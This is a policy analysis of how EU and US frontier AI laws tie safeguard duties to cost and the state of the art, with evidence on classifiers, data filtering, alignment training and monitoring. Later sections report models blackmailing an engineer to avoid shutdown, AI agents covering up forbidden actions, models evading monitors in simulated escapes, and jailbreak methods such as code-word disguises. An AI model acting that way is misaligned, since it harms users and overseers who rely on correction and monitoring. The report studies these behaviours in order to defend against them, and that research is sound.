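The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of the most capable models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". Article 55 requires these developers to "assess and mitigate" risks such as help with weapons or loss of human control, and to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". That phrase applies to the tests, and the article doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. The European think tank interface explains that lawmakers kept the wording broad so that it would not go out of date, and that standards bodies would have needed years to fill in the details.

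Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art". A developer is exempt only if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk with something less advanced. The code makes no exception for expense, although small companies get simpler procedures.

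The code distinguishes best practice, which is whatever the developers of these models accept as best, from the state of the art, which is the forefront of research and technology and "goes beyond best practice". If every developer used a weak classifier, they could all fall short of the state of the art. Judge Hand took the same position when he refused to let the tug industry set its own standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code a minimum standard of practice that might also shape expectations in other countries.

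Under the code, a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently also advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". The new classifier would fit this description well.

Rival developers would not have to install the classifier immediately. Signatories promise to keep their safety frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and to reassess them every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. The code's examples of such reasons include accidents and safeguards that have become less effective, but not the appearance of a better safeguard. Better tests are handled faster, because the code explicitly lists a large improvement in testing methods as a reason to update the report that a developer files on each model. The yearly reassessment could therefore make the classifier a duty within about a year, far less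 time than American regulators took over truck brakes and table saws.

But a signatory has to add safeguards only until the remaining risk is "acceptable", by criteria it proposes and justifies itself. A developer that already considers its model's weapons risk acceptable could argue that it doesn't need even a free classifier. Under Hand's formula, that argument would fail if the classifier prevented any expected harm. The passage about adopting the state of the art supports Hand's answer, but it is in the code's recitals, which explain the aims, rather than in the numbered commitments. The commitments list "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" only as an example of a safeguard. They do require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks, which makes it harder to defend leaving out a classifier that has withstood long attacks.

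### Who decides what the state of the art is

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code explains who decides when a new method has become the state of the art. The paper, co-written by Marta Ziosi, who helped to draft the code, argues that outside experts should have a say as well as developers. It proposes that a measure should be available, meaning that other developers could feasibly adopt it, and proportionate, which involves comparing its effectiveness with its burden. People who don't work for the company that invented the measure should also be able to verify its effectiveness.

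The second test would give price a definite role. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) describes a proportionate measure as one at "the optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Suppose two classifiers stop the same share of attacks, but one adds 24% to the computing bill and the other adds 1%. Only the cheaper one is on the frontier. If the expensive one stops slightly more attacks, both are on the frontier, and a regulator can't choose between them by this test alone. Eder and colleagues would then lean towards the more demanding measure if the risk is high or uncertain.

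Anthropic's classifiers would have some difficulty meeting the other two tests, because a competitor can't copy the whole design and most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing programme. The Future Society suggests that a company could disclose only part of a method where full publication would help attackers. It also wants the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to keep a register of measures that meet the standard. A register would let developers see when their duties had changed, which they might otherwise learn only when the AI Office objected to their safeguards.

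The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For a company with €10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than a cheap classifier would cost.

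Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does.

### Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI-generated content is the clearest example in AI law of a technical measure becoming a duty. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. One method is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. Another is metadata, a label stored in the file, which is cheap to add but is lost in a screenshot.

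Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the marking of AI-generated content to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may take into account the type of content, "the costs of implementation" and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". These criteria cover most of what a court would consider when judging a precaution in a negligence case.

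The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) interpret the EU's AI Act as not requiring companies to use a marking technique that hasn't been developed or isn't on the market. Once a technique is feasible, it counts as feasible for every company, so a small one can't use a lack of engineers as an excuse. Companies must also "continuously adapt" their marking as the technology improves. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the nearest thing in AI law to an official statement that a duty becomes more demanding as the available techniques improve.

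A watermark for text, for example, is hard to make because rewording a passage tends to destroy the pattern. As long as a watermark that survives rewording exists only in a laboratory, no company has to use it. Once several suppliers sell a working version at a high price, a company can argue that the expense outweighs the benefit for its product. If the price then falls to almost nothing, that argument fails and the company must adopt the watermark, without any new EU legislation.

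The European Commission accepts expense as a reason for simpler marking, or none, only in narrow cases. For example, a simple metadata label may be enough for a car's navigation system, because its spoken directions are unlikely to deceive anybody and can't easily leave the car. Technical output that a few professionals use inside a company may need no marking.

These documents use "state of the art" in two senses. In the code for general-purpose models, it means the forefront of research, beyond what developers already accept. In the marking guidelines, it means technique that experts accept "as good practice", which need not include experimental research. A promising method that one laboratory published last month might meet the first definition but not the second. The marking duty will therefore probably follow new techniques more slowly, but it is also less likely to force companies to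 install something that doesn't work.

The word "acknowledged" bears on the worry that firms will hide what they discover. A company that invents a better watermark and keeps it secret adds nothing to its own duties, because the method has not been acknowledged. If it publishes the method and others adopt it, its rivals will have to keep up as well.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced another voluntary code for companies in June. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part for companies that build or supply AI systems that generate content, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories can join task forces meant to advance the state of the art and share good practice. This is a sensible way to keep the standard up to date,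 but it gives the companies that must meet the standard a large say in how fast it changes.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December to comply, three days before the date of this report, so there has been little time to see whether regulators will require better marking as it becomes available.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed and what they added

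The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, gave companies that extra time for older systems. Its much bigger change was to delay the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that sort job applicants or control safety equipment in other products. Most of those rules, which also refer to the state of the art, were due to apply in August 2026, and the rest a year later. They will now apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

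Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This supports the sceptics who think cost is seldom the main obstacle, since the standards would still have been late if safeguards had been cheaper.

The same amendments created a new duty that depends directly on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it.

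Under a recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Its examples include filtering, training a model to refuse, and cleaning the training data. The text doesn't mention price, but the measures must be "reasonable for the specific AI system", and it would be hard to call a nearly free filter unreasonable. Companies would probably have to adopt a better filter once it was established. However, the legislature first had to name the harm, which it did in 2026, after these systems had come into widespread use. It left the choice of technique open.

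### The new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, European victims of defective products will have a stronger claim against AI companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and explicitly includes AI systems. American state courts have not clearly settled whether these count as products. Under the directive, victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the company was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and each member country must write them into its own law.

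A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A company can escape liability if "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anybody to discover the defect. Although this defence resembles the state-of-the-art tests in the AI Act, it depends on whether science could have revealed the defect, not whether the company could have afforded to remove it.

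In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the previous directive, people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the blood service. For part of the relevant period, no routine test could detect infected blood. The judge held the service liable anyway because doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection. On that reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a jailbreak by showing that no affordable classifier was available, because jailbreaks are well known in the industry. That defence would fail whatever the price of classifiers.

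Price can still affect whether a product counts as defective. As cheap screens become common, people may reasonably expect every comparable model to have one. Later English judges were also more willing than the judge in the blood case to consider what a safer design would have cost. But under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one has since come onto the market, so one company's new classifier would not by itself make other models defective.

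The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, though the company can try to prove otherwise. Some of the AI Act's moving standards may count as such rules. Courts also judge the company's knowledge over the whole period it controls the product, for example by supplying updates, so a developer that runs its model as an online service can't rely only on what people knew at launch. For Europe, this partly answers the awkward American question of when the manufacture of a constantly changing model ends.

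The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It excludes purely financial losses, such as those of a customer cheated by an AI sales agent.

### Publishing a safety plan in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and draws on "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must review it at least once a year. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that the framework must achieve.

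Suppose one developer publishes a framework that includes no weapons classifier, explains why, and follows it. A second developer promises to run the best classifier available, then switches it off for a week to save money. The second developer has broken the law, although its model is probably safer over the year, while the first may well have complied. Neither has to adopt the new classifier when it arrives. Each has to follow its own framework, which it may change the next year.

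A duty to disclose gives the public information and makes a company's promises binding, but unlike a duty to use good safeguards, it lets the company decide how much to promise. A cautious lawyer would advise promising less. The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a company that dropped the invented classifier, which costs $10 million a year, and paid the maximum penalty once would still save $9 million in the first year.

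The law's supporters chose this approach deliberately. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 lets developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence can then inform later laws. This is a good reason to start this way when regulators don't yet know which safeguards work. But Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators also weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry.

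New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's model. New York's legislature first passed a bill that barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban would have grown stricter as safeguards got cheaper, since a risk is easier to call unreasonable when a company could have removed it for 1% of its computing bill. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed the ban. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

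Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But if auditors check only whether the company followed its framework, they will have no reason to object when the framework itself requires too little.

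### How a published framework could become evidence against its rivals

A published framework can still affect what courts expect. In the tug case, lawyers had to find captains who would testify about other vessels' radios, but a lawyer suing an AI developer can start with its competitors' published safety plans. If four of those plans describe a weapons classifier and the defendant's does not, the jury can see that other developers thought one was necessary and affordable.

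*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the measures in a draft of the European code with companies' existing documents, and identifies relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the finished code. It listed no equivalent document for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

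A framework is useful evidence of custom, but weaker than it looks, because it records what a company says it will do rather than what it ordinarily does. Many of its sentences are also too general to show that the company runs a particular safeguard. By requiring companies to comply with their frameworks, these state laws make it more likely that practice will match the framework, which may be their most important legal effect. But the laws may also lead developers to write more vaguely, because developers know their words may appear in court.

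California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties and similar disasters. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether its safety plan was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. If one developer had adopted a cheap classifier, that would have counted almost automatically against those that had not. Under SB 53, a victim has to make the same argument through ordinary negligence law and pay to prove it.

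### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal version of reasonable care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to a court challenge. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

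The senators had published no text at that point. If the phrase survives, it would probably set a standard that changes as safety techniques improve, since a step becomes more reasonable as it gets cheaper. The commerce secretary would not have to wait for someone to be hurt before asking a developer why it had not adopted the new classifier. But the plan would also override state AI laws. If it overrode negligence claims as well as disclosure laws, it would replace the American rule that now responds most directly to price, and the result would depend heavily on how readily the commerce secretary used the new power.

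Three other major proposals existed by early December, and the news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators might criticise a company for omitting the new classifier, and the government might block its model, but the bill would not make the classifier a general requirement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The resulting standard could be very responsive, because officials could refuse to approve a model that lacked the best affordable screen. It could also be arbitrary or lax, depending on what they asked for.

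The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would give a company a reason to use the new classifier even if regulators didn't know about it, provided the classifier costs less than the damages it avoids. The incentive would be weaker for preventing misuse, such as a criminal tricking a model into helping with a weapon, unless courts counted the model's answer as an unintended action. Most of the draft's measures would take eighteen months to start.

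Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that outside evaluators would assess developers but could certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The bill would override the three state laws, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If a much better classifier appeared, only Congress could require it. It is odd for Anthropic to propose this, since it has done the most to show how cheap a classifier can be.

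To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The cost of safeguards might affect how the court weighs the harm to the developer. If the developer could satisfy the court by adding a screen that costs 1% of its computing bill, it would struggle to argue that keeping the model off the market until it added the screen would ruin it.

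Anthropic has reason to prefer fixed rules, because an administration hostile to the company could abuse the power to define safety. Hashim thinks this fear shaped the draft. He also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part on state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

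The table applies the question about a new, cheap classifier (or, for marking and images, an equivalent safeguard) to each law and proposal.

| Law or proposal | Yardstick | Role of cost | Would the duty update itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 code, general-purpose models | Acceptable risk, often with "at least the state of the art" | Greater efficiency counts as an advance | Probably, at a yearly review |
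| EU AI Act, marking of AI content | Technical feasibility and acknowledged state of the art | Named in the law | Yes, once the technique is established |
| EU ban on abusive sexual imagery | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | Enters through "reasonable" | Probably |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Safety that people are entitled to expect | None in the knowledge defence, some influence on expectations | Partly |
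| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer's own published framework | The developer decides | No, but frameworks can be evidence of custom |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable care | Much as in negligence | It would have |
| Senators' duty of care (no text in September) | "Reasonable steps" | Probably much as in negligence | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations without binding safety standards | Not fixed | No |
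| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Depends on the regulator | Only if the regulator asks for more |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluations, and liability for unintended actions | The developer compares it with likely damages | Liability would give a reason to adopt it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation, and a court's view of the risk | The court weighs the harm of blocking a model | No |

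## What AI safeguards cost now and how well they are proven

Several frontier AI laws and bills would require developers to use a safeguard once it is cheap and proven, with little or no new legislation. How much this matters depends on whether developers have such safeguards. A court or regulator would want to know whether a measure works, what it costs, and whether companies other than its inventor can use it. The answers differ for misuse, where a person gets a model to help with something harmful, and misaligned behaviour, where the model does something its developer did not intend.

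### Screening for weapons questions

Anthropic bases its weapons classifiers on a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. The list allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write sample questions and answers of each kind. They then translated and reworded the samples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new samples, without waiting for real attacks.

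In the 2025 trial, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten weapons questions. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The practical version, which refused an extra 0.38%, screened only for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues extended the method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74%.

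Further testing found ways past the older design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". One of the old classifiers read answers without seeing the questions, so it could miss the code words. After an average of 27 hours' work, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question in at least half the normal detail. Such tricks also make the model less capable, and two of them cut its score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%, although a cleverer attacker might avoid much of that loss.

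Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This raised the cost of screening by half, and they then reduced it in two steps. In their results below, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

| Design | Computing (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
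|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last step, which replaced the small classifier with a probe, cut the cost by a factor of eight. As a model writes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results:

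score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

A running average of recent scores keeps one odd word from setting off the alarm. When the average is high enough to bring in the larger classifier, the final decision weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

The final system's saving is about 29-fold compared with the older design. The 40-fold figure sometimes given compares it with the more expensive design in the second row. Some of the saving came from newer models and ordinary engineering, which alone made the larger classifier about three times cheaper to run. Another developer would have to make those improvements itself.

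The extra computing that safeguards needed was already falling within months of the first paper. In 2025 Anthropic tested a classifier that reused the guarded model's own computations and needed only one extra layer of them (a large model has dozens). On stored examples it did slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing. The researchers warned that people should attack the new classifier directly before relying on that result. So a design that needed little extra computing existed some time before there was good evidence that it could withstand attack, and a court deciding when the safeguard became available might reasonably choose the date of that evidence.

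The evidence for the final system is good on cost but less certain on serious weaknesses and wrongful refusals. Testers found one serious weakness and would have found about four at the older design's rate, so the improvement could be partly luck. Anthropic describes wrongful refusals as falling by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a different set of rules. The older design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be wrongly refused more often than the average suggests.

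The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provides some evidence from outside Anthropic. It tries to break developers' safeguards before release. According to the UK government, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours with a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still got past every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. A screen of this kind therefore delays attackers and deters casual ones, but a determined group could probably still get through.

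Other developers can build a two-stage safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, beginning with a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation is about biology. A plaintiff suing a third company could cite both systems.

Testing has to continue after the screen is in use, because attacks get cheaper too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October Anthropic declared that it had met its goal of having the system find at least as much as all the human participants combined. If a well-funded attacker can build something similar, surviving 1,700 hours of human effort will be weaker evidence of a screen's security than it was in January.

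### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A screen doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run the model without it. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much either, because users can usually undo the refusals with a few hundred steps of retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

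Researchers trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, a program searched every document for a list of terms connected with biological weapons. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, using 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training text.

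The filtered models did no better than guessing on biology questions asked without a list of choices. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by retraining them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a lack of computing power would stop few people. Good text might be harder to get, since the dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

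The filter's cost depends on how much text it reads, not on the size of the model, so filtering would be an even smaller share than 0.83% of the cost of training a larger model on the same text. But the developer has to filter the text before training. If it finds out afterwards that the model has learned material that should have been filtered out, it has to train a new one, and it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A rule requiring filtering for future models would cost very little, while an order to fix an existing model could cost as much as the original training run.

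Filtering removes knowledge from the model, but it doesn't stop the model from using knowledge that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the question, the filtered models answered well. A second technique, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Nothing they tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. (If a search tool can find the text, of course, so can the attacker, and the model adds less to the danger.)

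Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can learn to be rude or too willing to help from almost any text. If they are right, filtering is a safeguard against misuse, but developers worried about the model's own behavior need a different one.

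The main gap in the evidence is that the models tested were small. They were also weak. The standard test of dangerous biology knowledge was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, but O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the guessable questions. They measured a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. By 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their own data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The developers with the best evidence about large models had not shared it. This is what one would expect if the ratchet argument is right, but security and trade secrets are also plausible reasons.

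A model that lacks knowledge of biology is less useful to legitimate biologists. Anthropic has since studied a way to keep such knowledge in separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A company that runs its model as an online service could then give trusted laboratories the full version. The method wouldn't help with downloadable models unless the developer left the dangerous modules out of the published copy.

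### Training a model to behave well

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave AI models from several companies fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A screen for weapons questions would not have prevented this, because no criminal had tricked the models into it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to train this behaviour out of Claude.

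Training the model on thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, with an AI behaving properly, cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a human faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, even though they looked much less like the test.

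Training on test-like examples reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, whereas training on the advice conversations reduced it in both. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost stopped blackmailing anyone after it was trained on dilemmas resembling the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Sonnet 4.5 would have met a regulation requiring a near-zero blackmail rate on a published test despite this misbehaviour.

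A Claude model wrote the material, which is three million tokens long, or about two dozen novels, so producing it costs a frontier developer almost nothing. Most of the expense is in finding out which material works. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its own draft answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%. Anthropic has published the method, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently and that their account may omit some important details.

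Seven months later, a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

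The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to new situations, but the most natural approach mostly didn't. Their main experiments used older Claude models and three invented scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime). Lindsey's remark is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it comes after more experience with more capable models. Someone harmed by a misbehaving AI agent could show that a better training method existed, but would find it much harder to show that the method would have prevented that particular harm. For now, an honest expert at Anthropic might have to agree with the defence on that point.

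### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

Since developers can't rely on training alone, they also monitor what their models do. Often, a second AI model reads the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, and stops it if something looks wrong. That reasoning is available to read partly because many models have needed to write it out to solve hard problems. Nobody designed that need as a safeguard, and it may not last.

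Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). They increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and when asked, they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI had warned in May, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, that this might happen. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties useful for monitoring were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

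A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might catch most misbehaviour in one model and much less in its successor, at the same cost. In Hand's formula, the burden stays constant but the reduction in risk shrinks, so a precaution that was required one year might not be worth buying the next. The tug's radio didn't have this problem, because forecasts didn't become harder to hear as tugs improved.

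If a rule required developers to have a monitor read their models' reasoning, they could keep complying after the reasoning had stopped revealing much. A rule that required the monitor to catch a certain share of misbehaviour in fresh tests would stay meaningful, but meeting it could become more expensive with each model, or impossible. The European code of practice handles this problem better than most laws because it requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks early if their safeguards have become less effective, though signatories still need to notice the decline.

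In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". Formal standards can take decades to settle, as the American standard for truck brakes did. Truck brakes kept working the same way in the meantime, but a standard for monitoring an AI model's reasoning might be obsolete in a year or two.

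The most likely replacement for written reasoning is reading the model's internal numbers directly, as the weapons probe does, and Lindsey's team now puts more of its effort into this. But AISI doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace written reasoning, and detecting deceit is probably harder than detecting chemistry. A developer training a weapons probe can generate as many clear examples of forbidden answers as it likes, but it has far fewer reliable examples of a capable model secretly planning something.

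Weapons screens face less of this decay. An attacker can't use instructions for making a poison until they appear in the answer, perhaps in disguise, so a classifier always has some text to examine, whereas a misbehaving agent doesn't have to reveal its plan. The main threat to these screens is people, who can share a new jailbreak within hours, and developers can respond with further training and testing. Developers also have to retrain the probe for every new model.

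### Which safeguards resemble the tug's radio

Hand thought the radio was cheap, reliable if the owner looked after it, and available to anyone with a boat.

| Safeguard | Aimed at | Does it work? | Measured cost | Can other developers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons screen with a probe | Misuse of models run as online services | Well tested, though determined experts can probably still get through | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of traffic refused | The idea, yes, but each must train its own |
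| Filtering training data | Misuse, especially of downloadable models | Yes in small models, if nobody supplies the missing knowledge | 0.83% of training computing | Yes, the code is public |
| Training on ethical advice | Misaligned behaviour | On some tests, but alignment training often carries over poorly | Three million tokens, plus research time | The method is public, but few others have reported trying it |
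| Monitoring written reasoning | Misaligned behaviour | Less well as models improve | No comparable published figure | Yes, while models still reveal their reasoning |

The weapons screen is the closest match, at least for a company that trains its own model and runs it as an online service. It needs constant upkeep, but Hand expected radios to need upkeep too. Filtering is easier for others to copy and may be even cheaper over a model's life, since the developer pays for it only once. A court could reasonably hesitate to call filtering proven until someone publishes good results from a frontier model.

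Neither of the measures against misaligned behaviour is yet close to being as well proven as the radio was. Price explains little of this gap, since training on ethical advice may be the cheapest safeguard in the table. A victim of misuse can already name a precaution that a careless developer left out. That would be harder for someone whose files an AI agent deleted on its own initiative, who might do better to argue that the developer should never have released the agent or given it so much access.

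## How alignment research could be aimed at raising legal standards

Someone harmed by a misbehaving AI agent can't point to a well-proven precaution, partly because researchers haven't produced one yet. Some writers want researchers choosing projects to consider what a result would allow a court or regulator to demand. Jacob Steinhardt of the AI research organisation Transluce makes this case in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026).

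Steinhardt addresses technically skilled people who care about how society governs AI. They usually see two options. One is to work on safeguards inside an AI company, but he thinks this does little to change the company's incentives, since its leaders respond to commercial pressure and competition. The other is to move into policy, where they would give up the advantage of their technical skill and compete with experienced lobbyists. He proposes that they instead build technology that changes what regulators can see and what companies can afford.

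### Measurement and falling costs

Steinhardt writes that "we can't regulate what we can't measure". American fuel-economy standards became possible when regulators had a machine that simulates road resistance and so allows repeatable measurements. Genetic sequencing of bacteria lets food inspectors trace an outbreak to its source. Infrared imaging made methane leaks visible from space, and the European Union then set rules for imported fuel.

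His other mechanism is falling cost. Subsidised milk depots showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, and commercial investment then made it cheap. Compulsory standards have since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Wind and solar power got cheaper as production grew, until clean electricity became the default.

Pasteurization became a legal duty, but cheap solar power made a duty less necessary because a solar panel earns money for its owner. A safeguard that protects strangers from a customer's misuse earns the developer very little, so pasteurization is probably the better precedent. In Steinhardt's account, someone also had to subsidise the milk depots before the price fell.

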